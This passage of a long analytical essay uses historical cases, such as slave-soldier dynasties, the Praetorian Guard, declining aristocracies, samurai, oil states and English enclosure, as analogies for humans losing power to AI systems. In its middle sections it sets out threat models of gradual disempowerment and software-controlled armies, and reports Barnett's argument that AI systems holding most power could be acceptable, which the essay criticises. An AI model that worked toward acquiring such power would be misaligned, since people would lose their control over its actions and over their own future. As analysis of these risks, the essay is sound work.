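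Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised their armies. European kings depended on landowners who brought their own men and could demand something in return, and this bargaining led to limits on royal power. Sultans who bought slave soldiers abroad had less need to bargain with powerful subjects at home, but this also weakened those subjects, who might have built a more stable government.

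The difference in the length of reigns is more certain than the explanation for it. Chinese emperors lasted as long as European kings, even though China had no parliaments. In Europe, Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs and found fewer depositions where the eldest son inherited, which suggests that clear rules of succession also helped. According to Broadstreet's *feudalism as a contested concept*, many historians reject the idea of feudalism as too vague. The essay also points out that Blaydes and Chaney link the rise of mounted knights to Charlemagne, about three centuries too early.

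Roman emperors faced a more direct threat from their own soldiers. The engineer Joseph Saleh (2019) counted 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, and found that 62% died violently. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2011) found that about 15% of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 were murdered.

Soldiers or officers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperors' bodyguard, killed at least seven Roman emperors (Caligula, Galba, Pertinax, Caracalla, Elagabalus, Pupienus and Balbinus), about one in six of those who died violently. Armies in the field and rival claimants were a greater danger, especially in the third century.

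After killing the emperor Pertinax in 193, the Praetorian Guard auctioned the throne to a rich senator, who lasted nine weeks. The next emperor, Septimius Severus, dismissed the entire Guard and replaced it with men from his own legions. Like their predecessors, the new guards were armed, close to the emperor, and could expect large payments from his successor. The new Guard killed Severus's son Caracalla and three later emperors. Constantine abolished the Guard in 312, after it had fought for his rival.

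### Why many armies obey

Most modern armies could overthrow their governments within days, but many never try. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a very popular commander, in the middle of the Korean War, and MacArthur went home. But the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Londregan and Poole (1990) found that coups were about 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest.

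Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professionalism keeps officers obedient. In his account, politicians let officers run military affairs, and the officers stay out of politics in return. Samuel Finer replied in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional pride can lead officers to disobey, because they may decide that they serve the nation better than its current government does. He put more weight on whether the public regards civilian rule as legitimate. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats officers as agents whose obedience depends partly on how closely civilians watch them and whether they expect to be punished for disobeying.

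India and Pakistan inherited parts of the same British-trained army in 1947. Pakistan's army seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never has, which suggests that professional training alone does not prevent coups. Steven Wilkinson, in *Army and Nation* (2015), attributes India's record largely to its strong governing party and to its efforts to divide and balance the military command. Pakistan's parties were weaker, and most of its soldiers came from one province, Punjab.

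Dividing an army may weaken it in battle, since units that cannot easily combine for a coup may not fight well together either. Rulers who already depend on a dangerous force may need to build another before they can dismiss it. The janissaries, the Ottoman Empire's own corps of slave soldiers, murdered Sultan Osman II in 1622 after he had planned to replace them. Mahmud II abolished the corps in 1826, after winning over religious leaders and building up loyal artillery. His gunners shelled the janissaries' barracks, and thousands of people died.

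Coups are also hard to organise. Each officer has to guess whether the others will join, and joining a failed coup can mean death. In a stable democracy, nearly everyone expects nearly everyone else to obey the government, so obeying is safest. The mamluks of 1250 were a small, close-knit group who trusted one another and shared a reason to fear their new master, so each could be more confident that the others would join.

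### What rulers lost and what their subjects lost

Displaced rulers were in most danger when they tried to regain power, or when a servant also wanted their title. Turanshah died within months of reaching Egypt, and Go-Toba spent the rest of his life in exile. A ruler who accepted a ceremonial role could live quite well. Shah Alam, who had lost his empire, kept a court and ended his life on a Company pension. The rulers' legal rank often outlasted their authority by generations, but their influence over the future usually did not. The main exception is Japan's imperial family, which still holds the throne.

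Ordinary subjects' survival and living standards depended mainly on how their new rulers treated them. Egypt's new rulers protected the population from the Mongols, but Egyptians later suffered under the landholding system. The Japanese lived through both long wars and long peace under the shoguns. Records are too poor to show whether Frankish peasants became richer or poorer. Bengal was the worst case, because many people died in a famine while the Company kept up its tax demands. Subjects in all these places had little self-rule to lose, and most kept their language, religion and local customs.

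This makes the subjects' experience a poor guide to what citizens of a democracy might lose. Citizens can dismiss their government, so in this respect they resemble the king more than his peasants. They could lose that power to their own servants, and with it most of their influence over the future, even if daily life hardly changed at first. The subjects in all four cases also kept some leverage because their new rulers needed their work and taxes, though in Bengal this did not make the Company lower its demands in time.

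## Ruling classes overtaken by economic change

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and landed families supplied most government ministers. Their descendants have little say in British government, although the families were never conquered by a foreign army or overthrown by their servants. Landowners in other countries also lost their dominance, and some were killed. Landowners are the closest historical match for humans in a future where people still own the economy but machines do the work.

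### Why owning the machines might not be enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the landed aristocracy to attack a common reassurance: if machines do all the work but people own them, people can live on the profits and stay in charge. Millidge replies that this would turn humanity into an aristocracy living off a far more productive population. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, at a time when canals, factories and railways needed huge investments. They still lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Millidge gives five reasons:

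1. The most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave steady returns, but factories and mines could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook landowners.
2. Investors cannot buy a slice of everything. Most growth comes from new firms that outsiders find hard to buy into, and a very profitable firm can expand on its own earnings.
3. Owners cannot charge newcomers the full value of what they lend or rent to them, because they do not know what it is worth.
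4. Any wealth that leaks to newcomers earns returns of its own, so small losses add up.
5. Owners control less than they own. Managers know the business better than shareholders do, and care more about any one firm than a shareholder with stakes in hundreds.

The third reason explains why landlords took a much larger share of the earnings from farming than from industry. Suppose a tenant could earn £10 a year from a field after feeding his family. A landlord whose family has let such fields for generations knows this and can charge nearly £10. A cotton mill on the same field might earn £200, but the landlord knows nothing about cotton, and his neighbours have fields to let too. He might accept £20, which leaves the mill owner with £180 to invest in a second mill.

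The fourth reason is that owners can grow richer even as their share of all wealth shrinks. If they lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they keep 0.99ⁿ of it after n rounds, which is half after about 69 rounds and a hundredth after about 460. But if the economy grows tenfold during the first 69 rounds, they end up five times richer, with half their original share of ten times as much wealth. Their wealth keeps rising as long as the economy grows by slightly more than 1% a round.

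The loss is slower if newcomers take only a part of the new wealth and leave existing fortunes alone. In that case the owners' share depends on how much the economy has grown:

owners' share = G^(−k),

where G is the size of the economy compared with its starting size and k is the fraction of new wealth that leaks. With a leak of 1%, tenfold growth would reduce the owners' share only to about 98%. Millidge thinks that established owners in practice capture less than half of new wealth. With a leak of 50%, tenfold growth would leave them with 32% of the economy and thousandfold growth with 3%, though by then they would be about 32 times richer.

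Owners who grow richer could still run short of things in fixed supply, such as land, whose price tends to rise with total wealth. If the economy and the price of land both grew tenfold, owners with five times as much money could afford only half as much land as before.

Millidge expects most people to live better during this decline, which he thinks would take decades or centuries. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power.

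However, the aristocracy is a good model only for machines that own property or that obey their owners in name only. In the Industrial Revolution, the wealth that escaped the aristocracy went to industrialists and workers with interests of their own. If every machine belonged to a person and worked faithfully for its owner, no wealth would go to the machines. Aristocrats would have had little to fear from industrialists who devoted their lives to enriching them. Millidge partly concedes this, since he would ban AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control.

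### The case for accepting a peaceful decline

Matthew Barnett, who also criticised Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, accepts the comparison but draws a more optimistic lesson from it. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he pointed out that individual aristocrats often prospered while their class declined. Industry created most of its wealth rather than taking it from landowners, and many landowners invested in it. Everyone else gained too, and few people today wish the aristocracy had kept power. He also thinks that AI systems may deserve moral concern, and that a future in which they hold most of the power could therefore be good, provided that people keep their property and legal rights.

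He defends only a peaceful transition, and he would not call it peaceful if machines took people's wealth or made the planet uninhabitable. He answers those who doubt that law could restrain such powerful machines by arguing that each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most live safely because the law protects them.

This argument depends partly on whether machines can feel, which is unsettled. The commoners who gained from the aristocracy's decline could enjoy better food and freer lives. If machines feel nothing, a transfer of power to them would harm people and benefit no one. The aristocracy's decline was also slow to benefit many commoners, including English villagers who lost their common land to enclosure. And the people who judge that decline today are heirs of the winners, who would probably approve of the result whatever it was.

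Another objection is that wages moved much of the wealth from landowners to everyone else, but machines could save little if cheap copying drove down their pay. Barnett replies that machines might earn more than their running costs for some time, especially if regulation made new ones expensive to create. If he is wrong, people would keep more of the wealth, and the aristocracy would be a poor comparison for both his argument and Millidge's.

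Barnett's choice of the British aristocracy as his example is a more serious problem. British landowners fared unusually well as they lost power, and his example leaves out the French, Russian and Chinese elites who lost their property by force.

### Britain's landed families

The records of what peers owned at death are a better test than stories about crumbling country houses. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses all the available records for hereditary peers. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, their average wealth, in today's money, was over £20 million early in the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These figures omit wealth in trusts, which many families used to avoid tax, so they understate what the families controlled. Peers' wealth has returned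 to Victorian levels in real terms but not relative to the rest of the economy, a pattern that both Millidge and Barnett would predict.

The timing fits Millidge's explanation less well. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the 1870s and the early twentieth century, but the peers' wealth did not fall with it, probably because many already owned shares, mines and city property. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* dates the serious decline to the Second World War and after, although an influx of newly titled rich businessmen had concealed some earlier losses. By then industrial fortunes were shrinking too. The richest 1% held about 70% of private wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950. The peers seem to have lost more of their money to governments that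 answered to working-class voters than to cleverer industrialists.

Family wealth also faded slowly. Clark and Cummins (2014) tracked English families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that wealth was still correlated between relatives five generations apart. They estimate that a family keeps 70 to 75% of its advantage, on a logarithmic scale, from one generation to the next. At that rate, a family 100 times as rich as a typical one would on average be 25 to 32 times as rich after one generation, but only two or three times as rich after five.

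Aristocrats lost political office gradually as well. Of the 103 men who sat in the Cabinet between 1830 and 1868, 68 were major landowners. The House of Commons had 217 members who were baronets or the sons of peers in 1833, and still had 170 in 1880. According to City AM's *Forget the Old Etonian chumocracy*, aristocrats made up as much as a third of Conservative cabinets as late as the 1950s and 1960s, but the cabinet of 2010 had only one. The House of Lords lost its power to permanently block most laws in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. The House of Lords Library records that 85 were still members in March 2026. Their right to sit ended on 29 April, and the government gave 29 of them life peerages.

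### The samurai and their stipends

Japan's samurai lost their privileges in less than ten years. They and their families made up about 5 or 6% of the population. Most owned no land and lived on hereditary rice stipends from their lords. The government that came to power in 1868 took over these stipends and spent about a third of its revenue on them. In 1873 it began conscripting commoners as soldiers, and in 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds. Great lords received enough to invest in banks and railways. An ordinary samurai's interest often came to less than a labourer's wage, and inflation soon eroded it.

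Several groups of samurai rebelled. Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the new government, led the largest revolt, in 1877. A largely conscript army defeated him, and more than 10,000 people died in the fighting.

Yet most of the officials who abolished the samurai class came from it. Former samurai filled many posts in the ministries, the police, the schools and the officer corps, since they were better educated than most commoners. Other former samurai fell into poverty, and their position resembles that of people who might one day live on payments from a state that taxes machines. A samurai's stipend was secure only while the government wanted to pay it, and he had little to bargain with once conscripts could replace him.

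### Nobles and landlords in revolutions

Some French nobles tried to give up their privileges peacefully. On the night of 4 August 1789, they proposed in the National Assembly to end the dues that peasants owed them, and the Assembly decided that peasants would pay compensation for many of these dues. In 1793 a more radical legislature cancelled the compensation. The historian Donald Greer counted about 1,200 nobles whom revolutionary courts condemned to death and about 16,000 who fled the country. France had at most 300,000 nobles, so the great majority survived. Many who stayed kept much of their land, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated families whose estates the revolution had sold.

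Russian nobles fared much worse. In the decades after serfdom ended in 1861, they sold about half their land, which looks like a gradual economic decline. In 1917 the Bolsheviks seized the rest without compensation. Many nobles emigrated, and others died in the civil war or in later purges. Until 1936 the Soviet state denied the vote to many of those who stayed, and often kept their children out of universities.

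In China, the Communists took landlords' property and gave it to poorer villagers during the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to several million. The government gave each family a class label, which children inherited, and people from landlord families suffered again during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976.

Yet Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) found in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* that the old Chinese elite's advantage came back. The revolutions had made the next generation roughly equal, but the grandchildren of the elite now earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* describes Guangyu Huang, whose grandfather lost most of his land in the 1950s. Huang's father had no formal education, and Huang collected rubbish as a child before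 he founded an electronics company and became one of the richest men in China.

Alesina and colleagues attribute the recovery to skills, values and family connections that the state could not confiscate. Slaveholders in the American South also lost a large part of their wealth when slavery ended in 1865, but the economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found that their sons had almost caught up with the sons of equally rich neighbours by 1900. These studies can follow only families that survived, so the Chinese data omit any landlord whom a crowd beat to death in 1950 before he had children. The 16% advantage is also far smaller than the earlier gap between landlords and tenants.

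France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 all had mainly agricultural economies. Industrialists had not yet overtaken the landowners economically, so these cases are poor evidence for Millidge's five mechanisms. They do show what can happen to an elite that loses control of the state while it still owns valuable property.

### Why British elites shared the vote

Britain's landowners gave up their monopoly on government in stages, through laws that their own Parliament passed. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites did this to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered poorer people money instead, but poorer people couldn't rely on such an offer because the rich could stop paying once the unrest ended (the commitment problem).

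Suppose a revolution would give each poor household £6 a year for good. The rich offer £10 in any year of serious unrest, but such years come only once in five, so the offer averages about £2 a year. A poor household does better by revolting while it has the chance. If the rich give the poor the vote, and voters then tax the rich enough to pay each poor household £7 every year, the poor have no reason to revolt. The rich lose some money but keep the rest of their property. Acemoglu and Robinson's model also implies that constant unrest can make extending the vote less necessary, because the rich can never safely stop paying. They think this helps explain why imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

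The threat of revolt mattered in 1832, when the First Reform Act gave the vote to more middle-class men. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places closer to the farm riots of 1830–1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. The Second Reform Act of 1867, which roughly doubled the electorate, is harder to explain this way. Crowds had broken into Hyde Park in 1866, but the parties were also competing for new voters. Politicians hoped to find a "resting place" that would spare them further demands, according to Reviews in History's *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*. Parliament nevertheless extended the vote again in 1884 and 1918.

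Extending the vote took little power from the aristocracy at first. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) compared constituencies where the 1867 reform added many voters with those where it added few, and found no sign that the reform itself reduced the aristocracy's political role. *The political consequences of franchise extension* (Berlinski and Dewan, 2011) did find effects on electoral competition and the choice of candidates. The heavy taxes came half a century later, after Parliament had given nearly all men the vote. An elite can therefore lose most of its control through a concession that looks harmless for decades.

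What the elite owned also mattered. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in a later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), that landowners have more to fear from democracy than factory owners do, because a government can easily tax or seize land. British peers with money in shares and city property could lose an election without losing their livelihood. Slaveholders in the American South went to war to protect their wealth, which consisted largely of enslaved people.

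### Safe and deadly ways to lose power

Political scientists have much better data on individual leaders than on ruling classes. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, which records what happened to each leader in the year after leaving office. About three-quarters suffered no punishment. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that only about 8% of those who left under the normal rules, for example after an election defeat, were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 80% of those whom opponents removed by coup, revolt or other irregular means. Exile was the most common punishment, following about 43% of irregular removals.

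This tenfold difference does not prove that following the rules keeps a leader safe. Peaceful countries have both orderly elections and comfortable retirements, and a dictator who expects prison has good reason to stay until he is forced out. Goemans explains the violence partly by the winners' fear that a deposed leader who stays free might gather supporters and return.

Fear of punishment can also prolong a struggle. Klaas (2016), in *It's distasteful*, argues that offering despots a way out can save lives, however unjust it seems, because despots with nothing to lose fight to the death. Goemans and colleagues found that new democracies failed more often where the former autocrat had been punished. But bitterly divided countries may be more likely both to punish their old rulers and to lose their democracy, so leniency might not have saved those democracies.

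David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how monarchs with absolute power ended up as figureheads. English kings first lost power by force, with the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. After that, Parliament voted money for the army one year at a time, so no king could govern for long without its consent. In 1760 George III surrendered most of the crown's hereditary income in return for a fixed annual payment. No British monarch has vetoed a law since 1708. The later losses were as quiet as Kulveit suggests, but they came after two violent defeats had shown kings the danger of resisting.

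In 1914 France, Switzerland and Portugal were the only sizeable republics in Europe. Europe still has ten hereditary monarchies, but their monarchs have little political power except in Monaco and Liechtenstein. Rulers who resisted giving up power, such as Nicholas II of Russia, were more likely to lose everything. But defeat in war explains much of the difference, since the First World War brought down the Russian, German and Austrian dynasties.

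Accepting a ceremonial role did not always protect former rulers either. When China's last emperor, Puyi, abdicated as a small boy in 1912, the new republic promised him his title, the use of his palace and a pension of four million silver dollars a year. It soon fell behind on the payments, and in 1924 a warlord's troops expelled him. British monarchs have fared better, partly because governments find them useful and courts and voters have long expected monarchs and governments to respect the arrangement.

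### How the old elites fared

Nearly all British aristocrats, most samurai and most French nobles survived the loss of their privileges, but many Russian nobles and Chinese landlords did not. The deaths came mainly from revolution and civil war. There is little sign that economic decline killed members of these elites where the state kept protecting them.

British peers remained rich on average, so Barnett is right about their living standards. Ordinary samurai often became poorer within a few years. In China, the landlords' families lost nearly everything, and their descendants took two generations to move ahead again.

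British peers lost their special privileges but kept the same property rights as other citizens, and they could vote for members of the Commons once they had lost their seats in the Lords. Former samurai became legal equals of the commoners. In Soviet Russia and Maoist China, by contrast, belonging to the old elite became a legal disability that children inherited.

As classes, all these groups lost much of their influence over the future, though individual members often kept some. Former samurai planned Japan's industrialisation, and British aristocrats held high office for more than a century after they first shared the vote. They could do this because they were as capable as the people overtaking them, and their children could succeed in the same schools and professions. People overtaken by far more capable machines could not regain influence this way. They would have to rely on their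 property and on the law, but the law did not protect Russian nobles or Chinese landlords once the state had turned against them.

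## States that do not need their citizens' work

Nearly every government could seize its citizens' property, as the Bolsheviks seized the nobles' estates, but most governments leave most people alone, and many pay for schools and hospitals. The computer scientist David Duvenaud thinks they do this mainly because they need people. He told Robert Wiblin that Western states have depended on their citizens for the past two or three centuries, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In his view, competition did more than moral progress to spread democracy, because countries that educated people and gave them political power built richer economies and better armies. Those countries would lose that advantage if machines worked and fought more cheaply than people.

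Duvenaud expects unemployed citizens to have one option left, pressing the state for a larger share of what the machines produce. A government can put up with road blockades while most protesters have jobs to go to, but perhaps not when a third of the population is free to protest every day. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work. Governments that restricted protest might then outcompete those that did not.

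Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments than their wealth would suggest. A rentier state lives mainly on income from such resources rather than on taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI to give many governments the incentives of a rentier state. They acknowledge that cultures and institutions change slowly, so governments might not fully follow those incentives.

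### War, taxes and the bargain for rights

Much of this argument goes back to the sociologist Charles Tilly, who edited *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) and later wrote *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers fought one another constantly and needed money and men. Their subjects hid grain, dodged recruiters and rebelled, so rulers often found it easier to bargain. Rulers conceded assemblies and courts, and much later pensions and votes, in return for taxes and service. Charles I, for example, governed England without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon it because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots.

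In a 1985 essay, Tilly also described what happens without the bargain. He warned that many newer states got their weapons and military training from foreign powers, so their armies had never had to bargain with the population. These armies easily overshadowed every other organisation in the country.

But rulers have often mistreated people whose work they needed. English wages rose after the Black Death partly because labourers could leave for a better master, but in much of eastern Europe landlords short of workers tied peasants to their estates. Russia conscripted serfs for generations without giving them a vote. Tilly's bargain works only if people can withhold what the ruler wants, by hiding it, running away, striking or rebelling. Duvenaud's claim that useful work protects people therefore needs the condition that they are able to refuse it.

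The same goes for military service. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. Yet the kings of Assyria also had large armies with iron weapons and did not share power with their soldiers.

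### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Oil is a good test of the argument because it can bring a government huge sums while employing few people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a state's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for income, religion, the state's earlier score and whether it was an advanced industrial country. Reliance on oil exports at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered the score by about 1.5 points.

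The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of a new oil field worth $10 billion a year on a country of 20 million people. If the average income was $800 a year, the country would lose 0.93 points, but if it was $8,000, it would lose only 0.16. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, did not have this effect. This result supports Duvenaud most directly because it separates income that needs workers from income that does not.

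Ross suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. It also brings growth without moving many people into the skilled jobs that help them organise. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, doubted the point about taxes. He argued that heavy taxation there had provoked revolts but had not led people to demand democracy.

A larger problem is that oil states may differ from other states in ways that no list of controls captures. Ross reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance when he removed all fixed differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own pasts, using data going back to 1800. They tested whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals became less democratic as its resource income grew. Only eight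 seemed to, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on up to 163 countries gave no support for a resource curse either.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied using the same data. They pointed out that a country can become more democratic and still be held back by oil. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while similar states without oil go from 20 to 60, oil may well have done harm. They also argued that most of the two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

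Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. The timing fits the theory, since oil makes a ruler independent of his citizens only when the money reaches the treasury. The size of the effect is much less certain. Andersen and Ross estimated what happens when annual oil income rises by $2,618 per person, one standard deviation. Democracy falls by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They also concede that they cannot prove that governments' takeovers of oil companies caused the change.

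Better evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak year of production. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points more than the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell, protests grew and elections became more competitive. This suggests that people can regain leverage when a government needs their taxes again, but income from machines might never run out the way oil does.

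In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the small states are misleading evidence. Oil and British protection helped states such as Qatar survive when larger neighbours might have absorbed them. Without oil there would be fewer Gulf autocracies, but that does not mean oil stopped the existing ones from becoming democracies.

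*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises work by Thad Dunning which found that oil states in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that oil can pay for public services, so the rich have less reason to fear that poor voters will tax them. This is the opposite of what Duvenaud predicts, and AI could have the same effect as oil. Elites who once shared the vote to prevent revolution might tolerate elections more easily if machines made redistribution cheap.

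The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree about whether a general curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Oil therefore seems more likely to keep dictators in power than to destroy established democracies.

### Norway, Alaska and Botswana

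Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, long before it found its first major oil field in 1969. Its politicians could not easily pocket the oil money or use it to escape elections. Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad of PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, describe the process as messy but find that the government could restrain the national oil company, Statoil, when it needed to.

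Comparisons of more countries also suggest that the political effects of oil depend on the institutions a country already has. *Oil discoveries and democracy* examined 12 countries affected by the giant discoveries of the 1970s, comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries without such finds. Most became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not. Researchers at the University of Sussex and the University of Copenhagen followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries and found that oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose office only where democracy was weak.

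Norway is nevertheless a poor test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people, because oil made Norwegians rich while their government continued to need them. The country puts its oil revenue into an investment fund and limits what the government may spend from it each year, so taxes still pay for most public services. It also conscripts both men and women.

Alaska went further towards living on oil. After a giant field was discovered there in 1968, the state abolished its income tax in 1980 and since 1982 has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its own fund. Alaskans could hardly lose their vote, because the state is part of the United States, but they could lose some of the money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. His successor won the 2018 election after promising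 to restore the dividend in full, but the legislature has mostly refused to pay that much. Even voters with full democratic rights found the payment hard to protect once it competed with other spending.

Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, and it found diamonds the next year. In 1995 mineral exports equalled 35% of its economy, the highest share in Ross's data. It has held regular elections throughout, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson attribute this partly to older Tswana customs, including public assemblies where people could criticise their chief, and partly to cattle-owning leaders who wanted secure property.

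The San, a minority who had lived by hunting in the Kalahari, fared worse. The government moved them out of a game reserve in 1997 and 2002. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, but officials then let only some of the San return freely.

Institutions that predate the wealth therefore explain much of the difference, but they do not guarantee that democracy will survive. Venezuela had four decades of competitive elections, partly financed by oil, before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its democracy.

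### Rich citizens with little say in the Gulf

Citizens of the richer Gulf states get free schooling and health care, pay no income tax and often hold well-paid government jobs. The United Arab Emirates ranks about as high as the United States on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and length of life. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) are wrong to write in *Position* that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

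Citizens of these states have little political voice. In the late 1970s, Saudi Arabia scored 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest score that Andersen and colleagues recorded for any of their 36 countries. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 2024. His government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, on which many benefits depend.

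Gulf rulers have reasons to be generous to people whose work they hardly need. They want to avoid revolts, and they belong to the same tribes and religious communities as many of their subjects. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs. But neither reason applies everywhere. For a time, oil made Equatorial Guinea the richest country in Africa per person, yet about half its people had no clean water. Its president seized power in a coup and for years relied on Moroccan soldiers to guard him.

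Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf and make up about nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These states need migrants' work much more than their citizens' work, but treat migrants far worse. Employers can easily replace any individual migrant, and governments can deport those who strike. Citizenship has protected people in the Gulf better than being useful has. That is somewhat reassuring for people whom machines might replace, as long as nobody can take their citizenship away.

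### English villagers and the common land

People can also lose their livelihoods when others find a more profitable use for the land they use. The British Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts enclosing about a fifth of England between the early seventeenth century and the First World War, mostly between 1750 and 1830. Before enclosure, villagers farmed scattered strips in open fields, and many grazed animals or gathered fuel on the common. An enclosure act divided the land into private plots. People with a legal right to use the common received a share, often too small to be worth the cost of fencing, and people who had used it only by custom usually received nothing. The economic historian Jane Humphries calculated that a cow on the common could be worth nearly half a labourer's wage.

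Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer studied every enclosure act from 1750 to 1830 in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2022). Landowners may have enclosed the most promising parishes first, so the three researchers used a feature of parliamentary procedure as an instrument, much as Iyer used heirless deaths in India. Enclosure raised crop yields significantly and made landownership more unequal.

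Defenders of enclosure argue that the extra food helped to feed the industrial towns, and that industry eventually raised living standards for every class. The gains came too late for many of the people enclosure harmed, even if their grandchildren benefited. Irwin and colleagues date the long stagnation of wages in the early Industrial Revolution to 1790–1830. A labourer who lost his cow at the age of 30 in 1790 would have been 70 in 1830. The winners could have compensated the losers and still come out ahead, but Parliament, where landowners dominated and labourers had no vote, did not require it.

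Historians still disagree about how much harm enclosure did. J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that it created work in hedging, ditching and more intensive farming, and that population growth explains much of the rural poverty. Either way, villagers who lost the use of common land could still sell their labour to a farmer or a mill. Their descendants later used unions and strikes to win higher pay and political rights.

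### Why even oil states need people

No oil state has been able to do without people altogether. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the Shah's exports. In February 1979 his army declared itself neutral, and his government fell within hours. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that oil had weakened him because he had never needed an alliance with any social class to rule, so he had few allies when the revolution came.

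Rulers can hire foreign soldiers, as Equatorial Guinea's did, but foreign soldiers can also refuse orders or go home. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the hard part of a coup today may be persuading commanders and soldiers to accept it. If someone announced on the radio that he was the new president, people could phone soldiers they knew to check. With an army of robots, whoever controlled the software could take over without persuading anyone. Citizens would therefore probably be even weaker than they are in today's oil states if machines ran the oil fields and staffed the army.

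The comparison may also exaggerate the danger. Most oil states were poor or authoritarian when the oil money arrived, whereas several leading AI countries are old democracies. Their citizens could still use their votes and their work to secure rights to income from machines before they lose that leverage. Norway and Alaska both set up their funds when politicians needed voters' support.

### How people fared when the state did not need them

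Most citizens of these states survived, although Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, links oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions. Living standards ranged from Qatar's to those of Equatorial Guinea, which had plenty of oil money but spent little of it on ordinary people. Average income is therefore a poor guide to how a government will treat people it does not need.

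Legal standing depended heavily on courts and citizenship. The San could sue their government and win, at least in part, while Kuwaitis who lost their nationality had little chance of appeal. English villagers kept their personal freedom, but the law recognised only some of their claims to the land.

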